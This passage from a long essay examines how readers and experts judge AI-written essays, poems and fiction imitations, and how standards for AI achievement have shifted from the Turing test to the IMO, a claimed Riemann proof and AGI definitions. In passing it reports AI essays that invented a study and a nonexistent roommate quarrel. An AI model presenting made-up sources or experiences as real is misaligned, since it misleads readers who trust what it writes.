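In the University of Reading's blind test, GPT-4 beat real students by a little more than five marks on average, and polished prose alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Word limits kept it from gaining much by writing at length. In the Cambridge-led study, vocabulary one standard deviation richer than average was associated with only 1.6 extra marks, so GPT-4 would have needed vocabulary about three standard deviations richer to gain five marks that way. That seems a lot, so the markers were probably also rewarding correct and relevant content. The estimate is rough because it comes from students' essays, and a machine's prose may fall outside the normal range for students, as BABEL's did. The measurements also leave out qualities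 such as a confident tone, which could have helped.

In the Korean scores, too, the models kept a lead on evidence and argument when the mechanical points were excluded. The rubric covers whether evidence is appropriate, sufficient and deep, but it has no separate criterion for whether the evidence is true, which is a more serious weakness than its generosity about spelling. Even Mike Sharples's GPT-3 essay, which cited an invented study of learning styles, could have got full credit for evidence under a rubric like this one. If graders gave points for facts and sources they had checked, the same standard would apply to students and models, and models without web search would probably lose the most points.

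## Literary prose and expert readers

As competent machine essays became common, many critics began to ask for prose that a discerning person would choose to read, which is a different test from satisfying a marker who has to read to the end. Rubrics are little help in judging this, since the graders in the Korean study hardly agreed on which essays were creative. Researchers have mostly asked people which of two texts they prefer, and the answers have depended a good deal on who was reading.

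### Choice, point of view and surprise

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known case against machine prose in "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", which The New Yorker published in August 2024. He argues that a writer chooses almost every word, so a ten-thousand-word story contains roughly ten thousand choices, while a hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred. In an interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, Chiang called art "a concentrated form of intention" and said that generative AI dilutes it by turning small inputs into big outputs. He doesn't count the program's selection of each word from several candidates as a decision.

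He applies the same view to academic writing. A professor who has an idea for a paper but lets a machine write it has not done good work, he argues, because that requires thinking about every sentence. Chiang also compares students' use of ChatGPT to bringing a forklift into a weight room, according to *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities. The comparison is similar to Bret Devereaux's point about forging nails.

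Other critics complain about the prose itself. The novelist Vauhini Vara, quoted in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), described ChatGPT's voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". Vara argued that great characters aren't polite and great plots aren't predictable. In *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, Oliver (2024) agreed that AI was not yet writing good poetry but thought the reason was still a mystery, given how well the models did at other things. Chiang believes the nature of the technology rules out art, whereas Oliver allows that a better model could succeed.

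Blind tests can check part of this. If missing choices make the prose bland, readers should notice without knowing who wrote it. But Chiang also imagines a machine that produces an emotionally moving picture at every press of a button. He argues that nobody could feel rapture at each picture, because they would know they could press the button again, so some of a work's value must come from knowing how it was made. Blind tests can't refute this because they hide how the work was made. Chiang repeated the argument to students in the spring of 2026, according to *Award-winning author Ted Chiang to Columbia students* (2026), from Columbia's Asian American Initiative.

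### Poems by GPT-3.5

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published an early blind test of poetry in November 2024. They asked GPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five for each. As Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports, 1,634 people each read ten poems and tried to tell which were machine-written. They were right about 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, and those who weren't told anything about the authorship rated ChatGPT's poems higher on average.

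Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read the whole collection and found almost nothing original in ChatGPT's poems. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) also gives a crude rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88% of the time, so anyone who knew what to look for could easily tell the poems apart.

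About 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and many seem to have expected a machine to write nonsense, so they took difficulty as a sign of AI. The poem they most often attributed to AI was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript". Porter and Machery think people preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and Davis agrees. He suspects that Kipling or Housman would have done better than Eliot, in which case the experiment partly compared easy verse with difficult verse.

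GPT-3.5 was a weak model whose written bar exam answers ranked near the bottom. If its poems could please casual readers, those readers' preference is poor evidence of literary quality.

### Imitations of fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited more demanding readers. The researchers paid 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers received 20 excerpts from the author they were imitating, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. Three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions.

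The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared unlabelled pairs of texts, one by a human and one by an AI. For each pair, they chose either the better-written text or, with the original passage in front of them, the one closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

In the second part of the experiment, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author (trained it further on a narrow body of text) to turn such summaries back into the author's prose. They excluded the passages used in the contest from the training data.

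They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If readers choose the AI text 74% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 0.74 / 0.26 = 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human text are 0.26 / 0.74 = 0.35. The odds ratio compares the two:

2.85 / 0.35 ≈ 8.1

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 favours the human. The share of choices that went to the AI is the square root of the ratio divided by one plus that square root. An odds ratio of 8 therefore means slightly less than three votes to one for the AI, though it is easy to misread as eight to one.

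| Readers | Question | Odds ratio before fine-tuning | Chose AI | Odds ratio after fine-tuning | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

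Before fine-tuning, the trained writers clearly preferred human prose. Afterwards they slightly preferred the machine's, at 58% (confidence interval about 52% to 63%).

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper, give a more dramatic figure for the first result, an 82.7% preference for human writing. They counted the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, and majority voting tends to enlarge a lead. If each expert independently chose the human text 73.5% of the time, at least two of the three would do so with probability:

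0.735³ + 3 × 0.735² × 0.265 ≈ 0.83

Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits that annoyed the experts. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, flagged 97% of the excerpts from ordinary models and only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. Among the ordinary models' excerpts, the trained writers tended to dislike the ones Pangram rated as more likely to be AI-written, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect.

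The usual blandness of AI prose may therefore come more from how companies train their assistants than from text prediction itself. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares very short stories from different stages of training and finds that instruction training makes a model's writing more predictable.

### Whose ideas were they?

The contest was not quite even, because each fine-tuned model had trained on everything one author had published, on average 583 times as much text as the instructions contained. The human writers had the 20 excerpts and whatever they had read before. They were also imitating someone else for $75 a passage, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the models' writing to these writers' own stories, let alone to the original authors' work.

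More importantly, the original authors supplied the ideas. For a 250-word passage by Ottessa Moshfegh, the summary was about 190 words long and specified the events, the images and the narrator's feelings. Two published imitations of Marilynne Robinson, one by a human and one by a fine-tuned model, both include a longed-for berry, a vanished companion called Sylvie, a statue of a woman and Lot's wife. One expert preferred the model's version for its rhythm, citing a sentence in which the wind dies, the sun sinks and the side of the house cools. The human version has a typo, "status" for "statue", which may have counted against it.

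By Chiang's way of counting, people had already made many of the choices. But the experiment does refute the idea that a language model can't write a page that trained readers admire. It doesn't show whether a model would have thought of the statue, and with a 450-word limit it couldn't test whether a model can sustain a plot. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) says that long fiction remains difficult for AI, though the same model's results vary markedly with the prompts and the workflow.

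### When trained and general readers disagree

The two groups gave different reasons for their choices. General readers praised texts that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for writing long sentences. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and what a character's behaviour implied, and they penalised prose that explained too much.

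The experts also agreed with each other more. Their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) on writing quality was 0.41 before fine-tuning, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. The general readers had a slight preference for AI (57%), but their tastes varied so much that knowing one reader's choice would barely help predict another's. The experts' agreement shows that they were responding to something in the texts, but it doesn't prove they were right, since they had trained in similar programmes and may have learned the same tastes.

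Whether AI prose can compete for buyers depends on general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI's. Judging whether AI has met the standards of the craft requires expert readers, and they preferred AI prose only after the models were fine-tuned.

Sarfraz Manzoor, a journalist who teaches non-fiction writing at University College London, found the same disagreement in one classroom in 2026. In *My students compared my writing against ChatGPT*, he describes printing one of his columns next to a 700-word piece ChatGPT had written in his style and asking students to comment before he revealed which was which. He expected them to find the imitation hollow, but most preferred it, and a few called it more personal.

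Many of the students were from abroad, including China, and did not recognise the column's references to the politician Nigel Farage or to Pulp's song "Disco 2000". Their education had also taught them to value clear signposting and smooth transitions. The students who subscribed to newspapers liked the AI version least, and one called it "cold". This shows that readers can prefer a text because it requires less of them, but Manzoor gives no numbers, so we can't tell how often people prefer AI writing. The signposting the students liked would also earn marks in a college essay, so the habits that help a model write good essays may also make its columns dull.

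### When readers learn who wrote it

Porter and Machery told some raters that a machine had written the poems and told others that people had. The raters who thought people had written them gave higher marks, whoever the real author was.

A newer experiment on short fiction did not reproduce the effect. *Know Your Author* (2026) reports average ratings of 4.72 for stories with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the experiment had only about 250 readers. If the three groups were equal in size, the gap between the human and AI labels could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 points in the AI's favour to 0.6 against it, so the experiment could have missed a moderate prejudice against AI.

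Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their writers after telling them which texts they had preferred. One was "pretty horrified". Another admitted to "looking primarily for just readability", and worried that they had picked the easier text over the more unusual one. Several came to think that the value of writing lies in the process and the intention behind it instead of the finished text.

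A reader who praised an image as vivid and then calls it hollow, having learned only the author's name, was wrong about the text at least once. The writer who worried about favouring easy prose could check by applying the stricter criterion to new, unlabelled pairs. A reader can consistently still admire the sentences but care less about them because nobody meant them, which is Chiang's position.

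Some texts also make claims about their author. GPT-4's essay for a Harvard course described a quarrel with a roommate who did not exist, and ChatGPT's "personal" column described feelings that no one had. Readers who find this out learn that they were misled. An essay on whaling and the industrial revolution makes no such claim, and the quality of its argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

### Prizes

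The most prominent case of alleged AI writing in literature is still unresolved. In May 2026 the magazine Granta published "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. According to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026), readers and then a panel of five judges had chosen the winners from 7,806 entries. A critic who follows AI closely said online that the story seemed to show patterns typical of ChatGPT's writing.

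New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026) points to repeated "not X, but Y" constructions and to similes that stop making sense on reflection, such as a girl who "smiled like sunrise over a sink". Pangram rated the text 100% AI-written. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports that the judges had praised the same language as "precise yet richly evocative".

Nazir says the story is his own work, and the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, has stood by him. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quotes Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, as saying that perhaps "we never will know". Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that AI detectors are unreliable and biased against "non-standard" English. Pangram misclassified no human text in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, but those writers all lived in the United States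 and nearly all came from writing programmes there, so this result doesn't refute Kejera's objection. The case can't count as a literary success for AI without drafts or an admission.

Openly AI-assisted works have also won prizes. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists several, including three of the four winners in the general division of Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award in 2026. One winner apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease, while another had ChatGPT produce the initial material and then rewrote it extensively.

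The list also includes a book of poems that won Slovakia's annual prize for original poetry in 2021. Two people had trained GPT-2 on 2,108 Slovak works, picked the poems they liked and lightly edited them. A prize goes to the best output someone can select, so with enough patience even GPT-2, which listed Gettysburg twice in its Civil War essay, could supply a winning book.

### Good stories in repetitive collections

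A collection of texts can be dull even if each one is good, because readers only notice sameness when they read several. For example, all five of GPT-3.5's imitations of Eliot contain the word "city" or "cityscape".

A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose an essay question has 20 equally good themes and students choose among them evenly. The chance that two essays share a theme is 20 × (1/20)² = 5%. Now suppose a model picks its favourite theme 60% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 19. The chance that two of its essays share a theme is:

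0.6² + 19 × (0.4 / 19)² ≈ 37%

If a whole class uses the model, the lecturer will read much the same essay again and again. Each essay is no worse than before, and a marker who read only one would give it the same mark.

College admissions essays show this pattern. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis of 2,200 of them, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. The researchers changed the prompts and settings to make the model's essays more varied, but the gap remained.

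Later models have similar habits in fiction. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with stories that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote from prompts inferred from each original. The comparison used 304 features, most of them about plot, characters and structure. The models' stories clustered together, and the human stories varied more. The models tended to explain their themes and keep to a single tidy plot, while the human authors more often used flashbacks and gave their protagonists morally ambiguous choices.

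A classifier using only the features unrelated to style could separate human from machine stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. It did about as well after the researchers edited the stories' style, so better sentences alone would not have hidden the difference. But the comparison favours the humans, since editors had chosen their stories for publication and the models' stories were unselected. Russell and colleagues also did not ask readers which stories they preferred, and a tidy plot may well please more people than a fractured one.

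Readers who compare single pairs of excerpts, as in the Chakrabarty experiment, can't detect whether a model repeats itself from one excerpt to the next. The experiment included only one excerpt from each of the 30 fine-tuned models, so readers couldn't tell whether a second from the same model would have been much like the first.

People's own writing can also become more alike when they get ideas from AI. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) describes an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which some writers received story ideas from AI. Judges found those stories more creative individually, but the stories were also more similar to each other. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, and only someone who read the whole set would have noticed the similarity.

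## How the standard for impressive output rose

Once machines could earn good marks, critics asked for literature. People have raised the standard for machines in this way since the first computers. The habit of discounting whatever a machine has just managed to do is called the AI effect. It sometimes comes from reluctance to give a machine credit, but it can also be a sensible response to learning how the machine succeeded.

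### A sonnet and an oral exam

In a 1949 lecture, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*, the British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of "thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. Even a perfect sonnet would not have been enough, because his standard depended on what caused the machine to write it.

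Alan Turing replied the next year in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that proposed judging a machine by whether a questioner can tell its typed answers from a person's. Turing pointed out that nobody can feel another person's thoughts, so Jefferson's demand, taken strictly, would leave each of us unsure that anyone else thinks. He suggested an oral exam instead, which examiners already use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined a machine that had written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing guessed that Jefferson would accept a machine that could keep answering like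 this.

An oral exam like this is stricter than a marked essay, because the writer must defend choices the examiner picks on the spot. A machine could still pass it, but no text could meet Jefferson's demand as he worded it. Ted Chiang, who calls art a concentrated form of intention, took much the same position as Jefferson 75 years later, so even if he is wrong about art, he hasn't changed the standard.

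### Chess, then Go

Pamela McCorduck described the AI effect in *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of AI. Whenever somebody got a computer to do something that had seemed to need thought, such as playing good draughts, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. McCorduck also observed that other fields absorbed the programs that worked, which left AI researchers with the unsolved problems. A saying attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

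The critics were sometimes right, as chess shows. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program would need general intelligence to do that, and that it might then get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter had said beforehand what he thought winning would require, so the match showed that he was wrong about chess.

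Attention then moved to the board game Go. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best players. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 19 years later. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he gave the talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* in early 2024. In it, he complains that after each of these defeats people said they had always known it would happen, and named something harder.

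In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), Scott Alexander considered three explanations for the rising standard. It may be surprisingly easy to imitate intelligence without having any. People's egos may keep them from crediting a machine with intelligence. Or intelligence may always look like search, statistics or pattern matching once someone sees how it works. If the last explanation is right, a full account of the human brain would be just as disappointing.

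### The bar moves to the Olympiad

In the same talk, Aaronson ranked OpenAI's models by level of schooling. GPT-2 struggled with primary-school maths and GPT-3.5 with undergraduate material. GPT-4 could probably pass most undergraduate maths and science courses, at least those without labs. He thought it might find humanities courses even easier, but he was much less sure. GPT-4 still struggled with the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which the world's best school students get nine hours to solve six problems. Aaronson thought it was insane that the bar had to be that high only 15 months after ChatGPT's release.

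Aaronson had also bet his friend Ernest Davis $100 that AI would win gold at the IMO by 2026. Davis later worked out the crude rule for spotting ChatGPT's poems.

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that the IMO's president confirmed DeepMind's 35 points out of 42 as "a gold medal score". *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model worked under the students' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. These results meant that Davis lost the bet on the terms Aaronson described.

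Davis might still be right if winning gold requires entering the contest. El País' *Cómo los gigantes de la IA intentaron tomar al asalto* (2026) calls the news of the medals a lie, because the companies did not win any and nobody outside them knows how much time or computing power they used. The newspaper also objects that the companies took the headlines from some 600 teenagers. These are fair complaints about the publicity, but they don't change the proofs, which earned the points.

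*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. The contest therefore had little chance of revealing a new ability. But if this is right, AI was already close to gold level before anyone noticed, so the argument doesn't support people who thought that standard was out of reach. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* was less careful, remarking that the models had beaten some high schoolers and jokingly proposing the 100-yard dash as their next event.

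A year later, models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got full marks at the July 2026 IMO, which only seven of the 666 contestants managed. According to The Straits Times' *AI scores 100% at top maths contest* (2026), the companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to answer within a time limit, and Xiaohongshu said the organisers graded its solutions. These conditions address part of El País' complaint, but not the part about computing power. An investor then tried the questions on four other leading models and reported that each scored 42 out of 42.

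### Twenty-seven years in three

In October 2023, Katja Grace's team ran a survey that included tasks well beyond the school essay. They asked for the same kind of forecast, and the combined answers gave these times until AI would have an even chance of success.

| Task | Expected wait | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a machine learning paper | 12 years | 2035 |
| Research and write a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference | 19 years | 2042 |
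| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 22 years | 2045 |
| Solve a long-unsolved problem in mathematics | 27 years | 2050 |

Within two years, AI had partly met the survey's standard for machine learning papers. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its research software to a workshop at ICLR, a leading conference, and reviewers scored one of them high enough for acceptance. This falls short of the full standard because workshops are easier to get into than the main conference and people had picked which papers to send.

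The best evidence for theorems is a bet between Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. In March 2025 Litt offered three-to-one odds, $750 against $250. Besiroglu would win if, by 2030, an AI working alone could write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems. He explains in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that no AI paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, but he expected one very soon.

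AI solved harder problems within weeks. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October it released hundreds of results at once. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports 706.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number *x* above 1 had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes below a million. The actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this kind of estimate is never off by much more than the square root of the range, which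 for a million is 1,000.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Within a day, volunteers from the Lean community ran it through several independent checkers and certified it as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false argument.

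Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. About five weeks earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050, the same year as the survey's forecast. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the forecasting site Metaculus had pointed to the 2040s as recently as July. When asked, Claude estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof in the following 40 days. Matt Schwartz did better, winning $200 from Litt with an even-odds bet in December 2024 that there would be a proof by the end of 2026.

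The survey required the machine to solve its problem "without more input from humans", and the Riemann proof does not meet that condition. By Alpöge's own account, he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude to the case where they might carry over. Claude then got ahead of him, and he thought one of its suggestions would astonish other mathematicians. He published before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Still, the respondents had not expected a machine to meet the full requirement until 2050, and the 2026 proof fell short only because an expert gave Claude some early guidance.

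Solving the Riemann hypothesis is also better evidence of AI progress than solving most of the earlier problems, because people had named it as a milestone in advance. If a lab tries a thousand open problems and announces the fifty it solves, each looks like a milestone, though the fifty may just be the ones that suit a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, wrote that this was the one result people had singled out for decades as a warning sign.

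### Correct but hard to read

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, predicts that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can explain and reconstruct the proof's ideas themselves, which will probably take years. (The title is an ironic use of "stochastic parrots", a dismissive term for language models coined in 2021.) The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the proof but found it slightly unsatisfying that it came from AI.

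Mathematicians have long expected a proof to show why something is true. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map, mathematicians complained that the proof didn't do this. The same complaint about AI today applies that older standard.

The higher standard also applies to the quality of the writing. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards proving it for many years. She said that the AI's proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics and mentioned earlier results by name without explaining them. So a program that can get a first for a lucid essay on Darwin, with plenty of earlier answers to imitate, may baffle an expert when it writes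 up a new proof without any earlier version to follow.

Models perform unevenly on tests of research ability. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that in June the best model got six or seven of ten research-level questions basically right. Three and a half years earlier, ChatGPT got the same grade, a C−, on a much easier test, a first-year law exam.

In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, of a kind that would take a leading expert up to about a day. It got 49 right, for less than $3 each on average. Judging research is another matter. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs gives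 50%, with a standard error of:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

The model's 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

Developers can train models using the right answers to physics calculations, but questions about a proposal's merit mostly have no right answer to use. Essays are somewhere in between. *Understanding AI* allows that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

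### Why people raise the bar

People may say "fine, but can it do original research?" for any of three reasons. Some don't want to credit a machine with anything that used to be special to humans. Others have discovered that a machine could pass the old test without having the ability they cared about. And people who build tests need harder questions once models score near the maximum on the old ones.

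Two questions help to tell these motives apart: whether the person stated the old standard before a machine met it, and whether they would have accepted a pass at the time. If both answers are yes, and the person withholds credit without naming anything the machine lacks, they are probably just reluctant. If they can name an ability they expected to come with the pass, and show that the machine lacks it, they have learned that the test can be passed without that ability. A test-maker who counts the pass and then writes harder questions isn't withholding credit.

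Litt set a good example by stating his terms, paying his bet early, and then explaining what he had got wrong about the test. He had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models were good at a fairly small part of what mathematicians do and made up for missing human skills with superhuman knowledge.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give a way to write this down. Let *f*(*t*) be a model's score on task *t*, from 0 to 1. Its generality is its average score over all the tasks that matter, weighted by how often they come up. A benchmark score is an average over a few chosen tasks. Suppose 100 tasks matter equally, and a benchmark covers five of them. A machine that scores 0.9 on those five and 0.3 on the rest has a generality of:

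(5 × 0.9 + 95 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.33

A person who scores 0.9 on the same five might well score 0.8 on everything else, because human abilities tend to be correlated. The two would rank equally on the benchmark. Dhar and colleagues conclude that testers should measure breadth directly instead of looking for a few tasks that reveal intelligence. They point out that people don't always prefer to use the models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a well-known set of abstract puzzles.

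Defenders of raised standards can therefore argue that when a system passes a test without having the wider ability it was meant to measure, the result shows a weakness in the test. Deep Blue is their best example. But they have to keep checking for the wider ability, because models may gain it later. Litt himself thought the models might be able to write any *Annals* paper within a year.

The critics answer that people forget each advance as soon as it happens, and that many proxies have now failed. One bad test is easy to explain away, but this becomes harder when the same kind of program passes undergraduate courses, the bar exam and the IMO, and then helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson mocks the habit of calling such a program "justa" next-token predictor. When a reader objected that GPT only seems to interpret sentences, he replied that it would then only seem to change civilization.

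Aaronson also made a falsifiable claim about contests that have objective rules and plenty of examples to learn from, and that nobody designed specifically to separate people from machines. In any such contest, he argued, it is only a matter of years before the current kind of AI matches the best humans. He admitted that these contests may leave out some of what people care about.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium problem, must now honour a standard it set in 2000. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the Riemann announcement historic but said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The institute has not decided whether to pay Alpöge. That decision depends on who earned the money, and Bridson has not questioned the result's importance.

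### Did anyone move the goalposts on essays?

The 2016 survey did state a standard for school essays beforehand. The standard required a high grade but not understanding, so an essay that gets the grade passes. People can still ask for more, but that would be a new test.

John Warner easily passes the two-question check because his book against formulaic school essays came out before GPT-2 wrote about the Civil War. He had no reason to be impressed when a machine wrote such an essay. Bret Devereaux stated his requirements for a history essay only after ChatGPT's release, but they were specific enough to be a fair test of later models. If a research agent meets them, Devereaux should count it as a success or say which requirement he left out.

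The check is harder to pass for a professor who spent twenty years using essays to find out whether students understood the reading, then said in December 2022 that essays had always been formulaic. The professor would need to name something that the model can't do but students who get the same mark can. That was easy in early 2023, when models invented sources and GPT-4 did badly on AP English Literature. It has become harder as models have learned to search, check their work and revise it.

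Most markers never said what a machine's essay would prove, because nobody asked them. Guessing at their past opinions, for example that a lecturer in 2015 would have been astonished by a program that earned an upper second, gives only weak evidence that they changed their minds.

Universities that now prefer supervised exams have a different reason. They can no longer tell from an essay what a student knows, regardless of what the essay shows about AI.

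### Lowering the bar

Enthusiasts also change standards, by lowering them. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test by fooling 33% of the judges in five-minute chats. The organisers had set the pass mark at 30%. Turing gave that figure in 1950 as a forecast of how well machines would do by about 2000, not as a threshold for thinking. Aaronson calls Goostman silly and the claim that it passed false.

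The standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is even easier to lower, because there is no agreed definition. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects the definitions that AI companies use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", while leaked documents describe an agreement with Microsoft that defined it by $100 billion in profits. A company can have a commercial reason to announce AGI early or to delay the announcement. Elon Musk claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that current models qualify by some definitions, citing Claude's skill at coding.

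Fletcher and Khan reply that software has beaten people at single tasks for decades. Google's search engine can retrieve more facts than any human can remember, and nobody calls it AGI. The comparison slightly understates Claude's ability, since coding is a much broader skill than looking up facts, but excelling at one job is still a narrower achievement than the word "general" suggests.

### Fixing the standard in advance

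At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, as decided by a panel of judges. He staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs to be about 91% confident for the odds to be fair:

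20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 0.91

The writing tasks include short biographies without obvious inventions, persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays. Another task is a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. AI may fail only two tasks, so Brundage can't win unless it completes at least one of the three prize-level ones, which are the vaguest. The judges will have to decide what "Pulitzer-calibre" means, much as people argued over "high grades" in 2023. The prize-level tasks also allow "little or no" human involvement, so people would dispute whether a collaboration like Alpöge's counts.

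*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores this on ten abilities worth 10 points each, taken from a standard theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 got 27 points out of 100 and GPT-5 got 57. Reading and writing together count as one of the ten abilities, and writing clear, organised prose, as a good essay requires, is worth 3 of the 100 points.

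That figure depends on the list, and a historian might reasonably object that a good essay also draws on general knowledge, reasoning and memory, which the scheme counts elsewhere. The total also hides gaps. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories, which any student does during a term. Publishing the separate scores at least shows readers what is missing and makes it hard for either side to change the list unnoticed.

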